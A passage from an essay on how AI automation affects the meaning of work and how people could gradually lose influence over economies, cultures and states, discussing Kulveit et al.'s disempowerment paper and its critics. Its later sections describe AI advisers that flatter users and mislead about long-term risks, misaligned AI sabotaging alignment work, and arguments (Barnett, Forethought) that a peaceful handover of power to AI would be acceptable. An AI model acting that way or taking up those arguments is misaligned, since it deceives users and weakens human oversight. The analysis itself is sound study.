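Her autonomy could grow or shrink, depending on who decides how to use the time the checker saves. If she decides, she can use the four extra days to follow up stories that her editor would never have given her a week for. If the editor instead raises her quota from one story to ten, and software picks the claims, she has less say over her day than before.

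In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, adds service to others as a source of meaning. He thinks working to meet other people's needs makes our own lives go well, whether we are nurses or bankers. The reporter serves readers who couldn't have found the figure themselves, but they no longer need her for that once they can ask a checker. They still need somebody to notice that the fire engines are arriving late, ask the mayor about it in public, and keep asking when he changes the subject.

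Of the things that make work meaningful, belonging is the one that automatic checking threatens least directly. A reporter who used to ask a colleague whether a source was reliable may now ask the machine, but she and her colleague can still have lunch together. A bigger threat to belonging is that the newspaper may decide it needs only one of them.

The effect of automatic checking on Wolf's condition of passion is harder to predict, because it depends on which parts of the job a person loves. A reporter who dreads checking dates and spellings would enjoy her work more if a machine checked them, but one who took the job for the pleasure of catching officials in a lie would lose the part she enjoys most.

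### Good results that nobody achieved

Danaher and Nyholm are mainly concerned with achievement. They judge how great an achievement is by four criteria, which give different results for a reporter who investigates and one who only queries an AI system and approves its answers.

| | She investigates | She queries and approves |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the result | An accurate article | An accurate article |
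| Her causal contribution | Without her, nobody would have found the figure | The article would nearly always be the same without her |
| What it cost her | A week, and years of practice | Two minutes |
| Whether she acted voluntarily | She proposed the story | She approves what arrives |

An achievement gap occurs when a result is good but no person did enough to deserve credit for it. It is the reverse of the "responsibility gap" in AI ethics, where a machine does harm and it's hard to find anyone to blame. The machine's designers can't easily claim credit for a good result either. AlphaGo's programmers didn't think of the moves that beat Lee Sedol, and some of those moves surprised them.

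Danaher and Nyholm distinguish three ways of working with a machine. A supervisor makes the plan and the machine carries it out, a maintenance worker keeps the machine running, and an order-follower carries out the machine's plan. Supervisors have the strongest claim to achievement. The reporter who queries and approves does much less planning than the supervisors in their example, a team of engineers who give a factory detailed blueprints for a car. She starts the process and has the last word, but she supplies only one sentence, while the machine chooses the records, compares them and writes the article.

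Her contribution is small but not always zero. Suppose she reviews 200 items a day from a system that is right 99% of the time, catches half of its errors and never rejects a correct item. On average, the system makes two errors a day and she catches one. The other 199 items would have come out the same without her. That one catch could still be an achievement if it took skill and she wasn't rejecting items at random, much as a lifeguard can have a worthwhile summer with a single rescue. If the system improves to 99.99%, she will catch an error about once in 100 working days.

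A drop in people's contribution matters more to the argument than a drop in their effort. Danaher and Nyholm accept that Mozart's operas wouldn't be lesser achievements if he wrote them easily, and that finding a less demanding way to do something can itself be an achievement. They also say that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. Readers would have little reason to admire a reporter for refusing to use the checker and spending a week confirming what it could confirm in a minute.

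Scripter (2024) objects in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that the argument is ambiguous. It might mean only that some achievements will disappear, which is easy to accept, or that work as a whole will offer fewer of them. The second claim holds only if automation removes more opportunities for achievement than it creates. Philosophical analysis can't establish that, and economists disagree about the parallel question of whether machines replace labour or make it more useful. The reporter might use her four free days to compare fire services in twenty cities, which no local paper could have afforded before.

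Scripter also thinks that people who follow a machine's orders have mainly lost autonomy, so "achievement gap" is the wrong term for their situation. Danaher and Nyholm's example is an Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm, and Scripter finds picking goods a curious example of a threatened achievement. He seems right about the warehouse. But the reporter could lose achievement without losing autonomy, since she could be entirely free to reject any article and still contribute almost nothing to the ones she approves.

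Employers could respond to an achievement gap by offering more of the other goods of work, such as training, friendlier teams or more freedom in how people do their remaining tasks. Danaher and Nyholm mention this but doubt it would be enough. Autonomy and good company may mean little to someone who spends the day stapling sheets of paper together, and automation may threaten those goods too.

### Lederman's dread

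Lederman's essay starts from the fits of dread he has had about once a week since ChatGPT appeared. He dreads a world where machines do all necessary work, including mathematics and philosophy, whether that takes two years or two hundred. He sets aside the possibility that AI kills people or leaves them poor, and asks whether even the best case would be an irreparable loss.

His first candidate for such a loss is discovery. As a child he admired the polar explorers Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott, who raced to the South Pole on foot, ski and sled shortly before aircraft made such journeys obsolete. Mathematicians may now be in the same position. Discovery requires being first, so if machines prove the theorems first, people can't build their lives around it. After the essay appeared, OpenAI published its hundreds of machine-written manuscripts, which make this worry less hypothetical.

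But Lederman concludes that being first isn't what matters. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think any less of Fleming's life, because his discovery is still what saved people here. This is a good argument against caring about priority, but a mathematician overtaken by machines can take less comfort from it, because Fleming did something for us that the aliens hadn't. If a machine both makes the discovery and delivers it to people, she loses the contribution as well as the priority.

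So the loss of service is the more serious one. Lederman agrees that it would be a real loss but rejects the stronger view that nothing could make up for it. He thinks that people who regret the end of disease because they can no longer be heroes are being narcissistic, and that pessimists forget how bad most work is. He expects that love, friendship and new works of art could more than compensate.

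He then explains the dread as grief, which a person can reasonably feel about a change that is good overall. His in-laws live in an Italian mountain village where the dialect has separate words for chestnuts at each stage of preparation, and every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people no longer speak the dialect. The old people miss that life but don't want it back, because they couldn't be sure of a meal then.

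This seems an accurate description of a generation that grew up valuing work and then lost it. It is less clear that their grandchildren would be missing nothing. A grandchild who has never been useful to a stranger might not grieve, but if service is good in itself, as Lederman says, her life lacks something whether or not she notices. He has to rely on the other goods being large enough to make up for this.

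Lederman also fears no longer being able to follow what is going on. He isn't a star in his field, but he understands enough of what the stars do to feel part of a common project. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, fears that a superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. An automatic checker that gave only verdicts would make this problem worse, while one that could explain the proofs it checked would let mathematicians take part as readers. Lederman thinks some truths are worth understanding even if someone else discovered them first. He admits that this consoles him little, because he was trained to produce knowledge.

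### Games, chess and a solved world

John Danaher welcomes much of what Lederman dreads. "Work is bad for most people most of the time," he writes in *Automation and Utopia*, and he wants to hasten the day when nobody needs human workers. He expects AI to cut people off from some sources of meaning, above all discovering truths and solving moral problems. In Scripter's summary, the remaining sources are the enjoyment of beauty and of games, and Danaher speculates that people could lead meaningful lives playing games in virtual worlds.

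The idea depends on a broad definition of games. In the 1970s, the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. This covers chess and bridge, but also running a marathon or skiing to the South Pole when one could fly there. Lederman prefers to call such activities artificial projects.

This is compatible with Danaher and Nyholm's claim that nobody earns praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, because the reporter and the climber have different goals. The reporter wants an accurate figure, so doing without the checker adds effort but nothing that she or her readers wanted. A climber wants to climb the mountain, and she can't do that by taking a helicopter to the top. Danaher and Nyholm allow for this when they count Lee Sedol's 18 world titles as achievements, even though they think the world was neither better nor worse for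 his winning them.

Chess is the usual example of an activity that people kept doing after machines became better at it. Lederman points out that Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer more than twenty years ago and that chess "has never been more popular", though he gives no figures. He adds that people didn't give up the high jump when others invented flight.

This is good evidence that people can care about doing something that machines do better, but it is weaker evidence about work. Chess players compete against one another under rules that forbid engines, and spectators come to see what people can do, whereas a newspaper's readers mostly want to know whether the fire station is open. In a comment on Lederman's essay, Jason Polak similarly objects that people watch the high jump to see a human jump, but want art for the finished product. Lederman replies that people might learn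 to value the human activity in fields like art too. They might, but a reporter can't change what her readers value by herself.

Polak also thinks engines have damaged top-level chess. He says they have made the world championship less interesting because so much of the game is now technical preparation, and he believes this is why some players have taken up a version in which the pieces start in random positions. Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in November 2019, three years after his defeat, saying that he was no longer at the top even if he became number one. His despair suggests that people who have built their lives on being the best may find it hard to treat the same activity as a pastime, though it doesn't show that Go had stopped being worth playing.

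Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* extends the question to what he calls a solved world, where machines are better than parents even at caring for their own children. Lederman describes an argument from the book about parents. If a robot would never lose patience with a child and her father sometimes would, a father who insists on doing the job himself is putting his own wish to be needed ahead of her good. Bostrom suggests that loving parents might therefore give up much of child-rearing.

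Lederman is unsure about this, because a child's small daily needs aren't like a fatal disease, and the value of people helping each other may outweigh their doing it slightly worse. His reply has some merit, because sometimes a person wants help from somebody in particular. A girl who looks for her father in the crowd at a school play wouldn't accept a more attentive stranger in his place. Purposes of this kind could survive in a solved world, because a machine wouldn't be the person she wanted. But few jobs depend on them. A patient may want her own doctor to break bad news, but she probably doesn't mind who checks the slide.

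On Lederman's account, people could still pursue two other purposes, understanding things and shaping their own characters. He calls the second the one job no machine can take away. Both are available to anyone with enough free time. Polak doubts that most people could find enough meaning in such projects, and says only academics would imagine they could. Lederman answers that academics are unusually attached to their jobs and that other people may be better at finding meaning elsewhere. Another commenter, retired for more than four years, says he goes to films, plays video games, doesn't look for meaning and is happy.

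### What happens when people hand over the task

Experiments can test how people feel after letting an AI system do part of their work, though they can't show what a solved world would be like. Yukun Liu, Suqing Wu and three colleagues ran four studies in which more than 3,500 people in all did ordinary office tasks, such as writing a performance review or brainstorming ideas. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a second one unaided, while others did both without help (Fortune, 2025).

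*Research*, the American Association for Physician Leadership's reprint of the researchers' Harvard Business Review article, reports that AI improved the work, and that performance reviews became longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when people moved on to a task without AI, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed fairly steady among people who had never used AI. People felt less in control while they worked with AI, and regained their sense of control when they worked alone.

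These results are about the next task, so they apply best to jobs that mix assisted and unaided work. Part of the effect may be contrast, since writing an email unaided seems more tedious just after a machine has written one for you. Someone who only approved AI output would never feel that contrast, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes a later experiment that measured meaning directly, with about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management. They did a writing task by hand, by working through their own ideas with AI, or by copying and pasting what the AI wrote. Compared with writing by hand, copying and pasting lowered people's sense of ownership by nearly 20%, and their confidence in their ability and the meaning they found in the work by nearly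 10% each. People who worked through their ideas with AI scored about the same as those who wrote by hand.

The people who copied and pasted also enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result, by up to 29%. An employer who only asked staff whether they liked the new system could therefore miss the loss of meaning. The enjoyment didn't last. When everyone then did a second task by hand, the former copiers were 21% less satisfied with their work than people who had written by hand throughout, and their confidence and sense of meaning were still lower.

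Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, came closest to testing a job that consists of querying an AI and approving its output. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. One group could only prompt the AI and accept or reject its text, with instructions not to add any ideas. A second group supplied the idea and outline and left the drafting and editing to the AI. A third group worked with the AI throughout.

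Students who could only approve saved no more time than the others. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how far the process let them achieve what they wanted fell from 5.10 to 4.31. Readers found their stories less interesting than the ones the students had written alone. In essays about the experience, these students expressed less pride than the other two groups, and one described a story they were "far from proud of".

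The evidence on satisfaction is weaker than the study's summary implies. On the second day, the students who could only approve were less satisfied than the other groups, but once the researchers adjusted for how each student had felt on the first day, the differences between groups could have been due to chance. The study used ChatGPT 3.5, an old model, and some of the disappointment was with flat stories that a newer model might have improved. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the loss of satisfaction to persist even with better models because people want to use their own judgement, which is plausible but untested. They also suggest that approving may suit routine tasks that nobody found satisfying.

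How much people do themselves mattered in other studies too. In an experiment with 486 people, described in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), a way of working that prompted people to reflect and left them in the lead improved their ideas and preserved their sense of ownership. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Letting AI Do Your Work Erodes Your Confidence* describes a study of 1,923 American and Canadian workers. Those who accepted AI answers with little change were less confident and felt less ownership of their ideas, while those who edited or rejected the answers felt surer of their reasoning. But this may be because confident people are more willing to reject an answer.

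Believing that a machine did the creative part of a task may make the work feel less meaningful. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) compared people who saw a slogan labelled as AI-made with people who saw the same slogan without that label. According to Brookings, an American research institution with which Nikolova is affiliated, those who saw the label found the task slightly less meaningful and were noticeably less willing to put effort into it.

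Some findings are positive. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* reports that working with AI can make employees moderately more engaged, partly because they find the work more meaningful. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found their work more meaningful when they took part in decisions and stayed accountable for the outcome. Both findings concern active collaboration, so people who only approve AI output could still find their work less meaningful.

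All the quantitative experiments cited here used short tasks, and the writing test at Penn State took under half an hour. None spent a year following people whose jobs had turned into reviewing AI output. Such people might get used to it, find new things to take pride in, or resign. The software company where developers' approvals without comment roughly doubled would have been a good place to ask, but that study counted reviews and didn't measure how the reviewers felt.

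### Meaning, income and status

People who lose a job to a machine usually lose several things at once, so it is easy to misjudge which loss makes them unhappy. If the reporter's newspaper keeps her on with the same title and full pay to approve articles that a machine writes, she loses the meaning she found in her work. If it instead halves her pay and lets her go on investigating, she keeps most of that meaning. A government payment could replace the lost income in the second case, but it would not restore the meaning lost in the first.

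For many people, income is a more urgent problem than meaning. One reader called Lederman remarkably sanguine, arguing that people who can't afford food and shelter won't have time to worry about self-fulfilment. Lederman agreed that the distribution of the gains from AI is the more important practical question. That distribution depends on wages and bargaining power, which automation could weaken.

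Status is different because it depends on comparison. Sedol's complaint that he couldn't be at the top even as number one was at least partly about status, and so is Lederman's admission that he grew up believing the prize goes to whoever is first. A machine lowers a person's status only if people rank her against it. Employers make that comparison whenever they choose between hiring a person and buying software. Chess players mostly don't, which may be part of why their game is doing well.

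Some people's jobs give them little meaning to lose. In 2021, Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice". He had looked for a job that would leave him time for himself, failed to find one, and cycled to Tibet. Many overworked young Chinese people took up the phrase. In the same year, the American online forum r/antiwork, whose motto is "Unemployment for all, not only the rich!", became very popular. Danaher and Nyholm note that most people don't choose their work very freely, since they need the money.

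A clerk who spends her days comparing invoices with delivery notes might be glad to let a machine take over if she kept her income. She could then look for meaning in her family, a choir or a better job. If she lost the income too, she would be worse off, even though she had lost nothing she valued in the work itself.

She might also gain little if she kept the job and the machine only changed how she did it. In a study of 408 people, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (*Beyond Performance*, 2026) found that doing a task with AI reduced its perceived meaning and people's sense of ownership, but less so among those who were highly satisfied with their jobs. Their paper is only a conference abstract, but if the finding holds up, the people who like their work least would lose the most meaning when they start working with AI, and their best hope of gaining from automation would be to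 leave the job with their income intact.

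## How people could lose influence once institutions stop needing them

A clerk who leaves a dull job but keeps her income depends on someone being willing to keep paying it. While she worked, her employer paid her because it needed the invoices checked. Once a machine checks them, the money has to come from a law, a pension fund or someone's kindness, and she has little to bargain with if it stops. Many people have influence over companies and governments partly because they are needed in this way.

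*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could slowly take away people's influence. In this account, that could happen even if AI systems follow their instructions and never conspire, because each company, ministry and household finds it useful to hand over a little more to them. Most other accounts of AI catastrophe involve a machine that deceives its makers and seizes power.

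### Six claims

AI researchers call a machine "aligned" if it does what people want. Kulveit and his co-authors apply the word to economies, states and cultures, and make six claims about them.

1. These large systems broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
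3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so when one drifts it can pull the others along.
6. If enough of them drift together, people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently. In the extreme case they could die out.

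The claim that institutions have broadly served people has to allow for many wars and a lot of pollution. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defends the claim by pointing out that people have become richer, longer-lived and far more numerous. One could also ask whether people ever controlled the economy. Nobody steers it, but the argument only requires that the economy goes badly wrong when too many people stop cooperating, and that somebody then has to fix it.

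The central idea is implicit control, the influence people have over an institution because it needs their work. It is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Suppose a mayor wants the fire service to neglect the neighbourhoods that voted against him. Voters can remove him at the next election, which is explicit control. But he also needs crews to drive the engines and clerks to draw up the rota. Some of them will refuse, and one will probably ring a reporter. The crews have a veto because nobody else can do the job, even though no law gives them one. If obedient machines ran the service, that veto would disappear without any change to the election rules.

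The fourth claim is that institutions lose a restraint when AI systems replace reluctant people. A website that earns money per click already has a reason to publish alarming rubbish, but some human editors are ashamed to do it, and others get tired. Shame and fatigue don't limit an AI system that its owner has told to maximise clicks.

### The economy

People take part in the economy as workers, customers, managers and owners. In the United States, employees' pay makes up more than half of national income, and household spending is about two-thirds of GDP. Pay and spending are connected because most households spend what they earn and firms make what households will buy.

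Competition would push institutions to replace people's work with AI first, and then many of their decisions. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, a financial firm installs AI traders that beat human ones, so its rivals install them too. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI system's strategy, and the share price collapses because the system's strategy was better. At each step, the people who hand over control benefit, at least for a while.

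People could start to lose influence before AI systems work independently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI assistants, argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If these teams outcompete other people because they are more efficient, but their output reflects the assistant's values more than the person's, important work could drift away from human values while people are still employed to do it.

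As wages shrink, strikes lose their force and households have less to spend. Companies that sell chips, electricity and data centres to one another could keep growing while bakeries and housebuilders lose customers. Total output might still rise, so the usual measure of a healthy economy wouldn't show the problem.

### Culture

People make songs, religions, jokes and political ideas, and they choose which ones to pass on. This has limited what a culture can become, because a culture that leaves its members unable to work or raise children tends to die out. The Shakers, an American sect that forbids sex, have only a few members left. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum that critiques the paper, calls this a great point and accepts that the limit would no longer apply once AI made human labour obsolete. Ideas that harm the people who hold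 them could then spread without making their society less productive.

AI replacements for human entertainment, argument and companionship are cheap to produce and easy to tailor to one person. Media companies earn money from attention, so they have an incentive to use these replacements. 80,000 Hours suggests that increasingly addictive entertainment could become a means of persuasion that shapes elections.

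According to the critique, people would still be the audience for culture. AI systems might dominate the supply, but people would dominate the demand as long as they had the money. Its second argument is that people would correct course, because those whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, while others will copy the people who are flourishing. This is plausible when the harm is easy to see. Friends will notice if a man gives up his job to talk to a chatbot all day. A correction is less likely when the harm is slow and affects nearly everyone, because there would be few unharmed people left for comparison.

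### The state

Governments need people's taxes, their work in offices, their service as police and soldiers, and their willingness to be governed. A government that neglects its people badly enough will run short of all four. Kulveit and his co-authors compare a state funded by AI with states that live on revenue from oil or other natural resources. A ruler with resource revenue can pay the army without taxing citizens much, so he has less reason to give them a say. Taxes on AI companies' profits could have the same effect.

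This comparison understates the problem in one respect, because oil states still need human soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. The paper predicts that AI will strengthen the security forces enough to hold off a revolution. The comparison also overstates the problem, because countries that already have strong institutions when the oil money arrives may keep them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it also still needs its people for most other things.

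Governments have an incentive to replace officials to save time and money, and because they fear rival states that move faster. In the paper's words, human decision-making might come to look like "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized". *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could reinforce itself in a scenario set around 2049. AI systems allocate resources according to whatever is attracting outrage, which makes human deliberation look slow and expensive. Institutions cut back on deliberation and delegate more. People get out of practice at governing, and eventually they can't contest decisions even if they want to.

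That paper goes too far in treating the loss as irreversible after the last step. People who are out of practice can learn again, as long as they still have somewhere to practise and the authority to act on what they learn. But relearning takes years, and an institution that has replaced its staff has no particular reason to wait.

### Where automatic checking enters

The argument holds even if people can still check claims, because a firm can replace staff who are good at it. But automatic checking does affect both kinds of control, and Kulveit and his co-authors make some of the connections. They expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". If a councillor asks whether she may lawfully close a fire station and can't assess the answer, she is still nominally in charge, but whoever trained the system has gained some of her power. Kulveit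 and his co-authors also consider culture that people can take part in only with an AI system's help, so that the system influences what they see of it.

The evidence on oversight suggests two further ways people could lose influence, though both are inferences. A benefits office may keep a person to review its AI system's decisions, but if she has too many to read, she will use another AI system to review them. If both systems learned from the same past decisions, her approval adds little independent judgement. The software company that came to rely on automated code reviews was already partly in this position.

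Auditors and building inspectors could also lose influence. They have it because a company can't publish its accounts or open its building without their approval. An inspector who won't sign can stop a project that the owner, the builder and the mayor all want. If regulators accept a machine's certificate instead, the checks may well become more accurate, but powerful people would have one fewer person to persuade.

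Automatic checking could also strengthen explicit control. A voter who can find out in seconds whether the mayor kept his promises can use her vote better. So her influence could grow or shrink, depending on whether the government still has to care how she votes.

### A smaller share and a harder life

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of wealth and decisions but may still live well. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even what they need. The paper compares people in the most extreme case to "cattle in an industrial farm". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that people could stay numerous and rich while permanently losing any influence over where civilisation goes. It calls the loss permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence.

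A relative loss can turn into an absolute one. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and AI-run organisations that answer to nobody own 1%. People spend some of their returns, so their wealth grows by 5% a year, while the organisations reinvest nearly everything and grow by 20%. Suppose also that the price of land keeps pace with total wealth.

| After | People's wealth compared with the start | Their share of all wealth | Price of land relative to their wealth |
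|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 25 years | 3.4 times | 78% | 1.3 times |
| 50 years | 11 times | 11% | 9 times |

After fifty years, people are 11 times richer and could be delighted with their houses, medicines and holidays. But they can afford only a ninth as much land, because richer bidders want it for data centres and solar panels. The same would apply to anything else in limited supply that both people and machines need. People who already own land would be safe as long as the law protects their title and they can afford the taxes, but tenants would struggle much sooner.

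### Why repairing one system may not be enough

Governments could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. This could work well, but families who used to depend on many employers would then depend on one government that no longer needed their taxes. They would have to influence that government through elections alone, without the leverage they once had as workers.

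Kulveit and his co-authors argue that companies that profit from replacing people with AI will spend some of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion, and so win rules that let them replace more people. Voters who rely on culture to push back would face the same companies, which supply much of the news and entertainment. The economy, politics and culture could in principle each correct the other two, but the worry is that all three will weaken for the same reason at about the same time.

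Influence can also spread in the other direction. A state that still answers to its citizens can break up monopolies and protect a free press, which helps keep it answerable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that dependence on AI doesn't have to end in disempowerment. The order of events matters a good deal because reforms are probably easier to win while governments and firms still need people.

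### Whether people would put up with it

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes the paper and similar scenarios for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. Jedlička notes that these accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out feedback that slows a process down, such as protest, regulation and fear, and treat people as onlookers.

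The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He points out that many of the workers threatened by AI are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier generations. He can imagine politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or autonomy to it.

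He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more strongly, which might soften the shock, while China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. A loss of influence that is supposed to be global would have to happen under very different governments. People may also act before the machines are good enough to replace them. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a point at which the expectation of very powerful AI changes politics so much that it redirects AI's development.

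Jedlička's objection is a good one against any story in which people become irrelevant without protest. It is weaker against the idea of implicit control, which some of his examples support. The screenwriters could bargain because studios needed scripts. The Luddites mostly failed, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. If strikes and riots work by withholding something that others need, they will become less effective as that need declines. So resistance could prevent disempowerment, but it is most likely to work early on, when the harm is hardest to see.

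Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He thinks a suppressed revolt could strengthen those in power for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before an uprising interrupts them. He concludes that the future could unfold in more ways than the paper allows, some of which still end in disempowerment.

### Whether owners and officials would lose power too

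*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work, wages fall to nothing and all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems could earn wages, developers could make more copies until those wages barely covered the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. On this view, the likely result is that a small group of people becomes very powerful. The paper, presented as very rough notes, includes a guess that disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

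The point about ownership is strong. I assumed in my table that some organisations answer to nobody, but according to the critique, there is no reason competition would produce them, since an owner can let an AI system run her business and still keep the profits. One reply is that people may find it hard to own a fair share of an economy that is changing very fast, because the firms that grow most may never sell shares to the public. Another is that shareholders who don't understand what their companies are doing may control less than they own. These replies show how owners might lose influence, but not that they probably would.

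The clerk, who has no shares, loses her bargaining power in the same way whether power passes to machines or to a few hundred people who own them. The objection therefore weakens the paper's conclusion about humanity as a whole more than it weakens the mechanism the paper describes. Even according to the critique, markets and competition could concentrate power without anyone setting out to seize it.

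### Advisers that tell the truth

Another objection in the critique is that it is unclear why leaders would let themselves be sidelined. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If developers have solved alignment, each of these people can have a truthful AI adviser, far more intelligent than any human, that would warn them of the danger and help them negotiate a way to avoid it. Ordinary citizens could have advisers too.

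One reply is that people often fail to act on warnings. Scientists have agreed about climate change for decades, but governments have responded slowly because each country bears the cost of its own emissions cuts and shares the benefit with everyone. According to the paper, AI representatives might likewise fail to solve problems that require everyone to act together, even if every person had a perfectly loyal one. The paper treats this as uncertain. Much depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes more intelligent at once. Better diplomats, for example, can find better compromises but also devise cleverer threats.

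People may also not want to hear the truth. The critique ends with the best case it can make for the view it opposes, a scenario in which about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers. Most customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. These systems are increasingly accurate about anything people can verify but misleading about the future. Some companies still sell truthful systems, but other people dismiss the warnings as attacks on their own way of life.

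The most worrying scenario in the debate for automatic checking is that a checker could earn people's trust by being right about dates, votes and arithmetic, and then mislead them about what will happen in twenty years. No user could discover this by testing it, because there is no answer yet to score the predictions against.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a machine does what its owner asks, the paper's argument can hold, because the owners are asking for more market share. If it means that a machine protects everyone's considered, long-term interests, there is much less to worry about, but nobody knows how to build such a machine. The critique argues that a half-aligned state might not last, because millions of AI systems working more than a hundred times faster than people would either improve alignment or sabotage attempts to improve it. It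 also concedes that people might be technically able to make their machines truthful and still choose not to.

### How fast, and how hard the competition

A slow danger should be easier to deal with than a sudden one. The critique suggests leaving most of the work until the problem appears, when people will understand it better and have capable AI to help. Everyone will also want to stop the loss of power if it really affects everyone.

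Wanting to stop this loss of influence isn't enough if people become less able to stop it as their reasons grow. How long they would have to act depends on how much better the automated organisations are. Suppose these organisations begin with 1% of a market and grow by 10% a year, while firms that keep people in charge grow by 2%. The automated organisations would reach half the market in about 61 years, enough time for several changes of government. If they grew by 50% a year, they would get there in about 12 years.

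The strength of the competition matters as much as its speed. The critique argues that only a few states and companies would have to agree, and that they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Game theory supports this up to a point. Suppose two governments each decide every year whether to keep people in command of their armies. Each gains 3 if both do, and 1 if both hand command to AI. If only one hands over, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Let w be the weight each gives to next year compared with this year. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − w) in total. Breaking it brings 5 once and then 1 a year, because the other side follows. Keeping it is at least as good when

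3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w),

which means w ≥ ½. Governments that care reasonably about the future can therefore hold to the agreement, provided that each can see what the other is doing. A trusted system for checking compliance would help a great deal here.

The result changes if a single year's advantage lasts for ever. Breaking the agreement then gives a payoff of 5 every year, so keeping it is never the better choice, however patient the government is. The result therefore depends largely on whether AI gives the leader a temporary or a decisive advantage. Leaders who believe the advantage is decisive may break the agreement even if they are wrong.

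### Whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad

In a comment on Kulveit's forum post presenting the paper, Matthew Barnett compares humanity to the aristocracy. Aristocrats lost much of their power in the industrial revolution, but hardly anyone regrets it. Many of them still lived comfortably because the economy grew, and most other people gained. Barnett thinks AI systems could gain power in the same peaceful way. People would own land and investments, trade with AI systems and live rather like retired people do now. The law would protect them, as it already protects each individual from the much greater combined strength of everyone else. He adds that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, in which case their gains count too.

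He drew a related distinction in an earlier comment on *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*. People could receive less than 1% of the world's income and still have a high standard of living, or they could be permanently poor and oppressed. He considers the first outcome acceptable and more or less what will happen by default.

Others in the discussion asked what people would have to sell once machines did everything better, and whether chimpanzees could have protected their forests by passing a law. Barnett answers that people could trade their property, which is fair as long as it keeps its value and protection. Among aristocrats, English dukes mostly kept their estates, while Russian nobles lost theirs in 1917, and often their lives. The difference was whether the people who gained power continued to respect the old owners' rights. English dukes could also send their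 children into banking or politics, but people have no similar way to join the machines.

Some writers go further and think people should want to hand over many decisions. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Forethought argues in its newsletter that a good future would include handing over to AI, and that the danger lies in doing it the wrong way. People might hand over to AI systems that roughly share their present values, or to systems that would think carefully about what is valuable and might reach different conclusions.

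If such systems would govern more wisely and kindly than people do, insisting on human control harms everyone who suffers from bad government. But the paper is about a handover that nobody chose, made up of thousands of separate decisions to save money or keep up with a rival. Those decisions would favor competitive machines, which aren't necessarily wise or kind. Even in a deliberate handover, people would have to judge beforehand whether a machine's values were good enough, and no checker has a set of correct answers to test that against. If people judged wrongly, they might no longer be able to take back control.

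## How human influence could be measured and kept

People can reverse a loss of influence only if they notice it in time, and there is no agreed way to measure such a loss. In armies, it may happen in steps so small that no one notices them until people have already given up their authority, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The paper suggests studying the same systems over a long period.

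### What to count

Kulveit and co-authors propose indicators for the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, they would track the share of GDP that goes to workers, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, and count AI's share separately from both labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make, and how much money the systems spend unsupervised. But a firm could keep paying all its staff just to approve a machine's decisions, and labour's share would hold steady while the staff lost influence. A board that signs whatever its AI system recommends would probably record the decision as its own.

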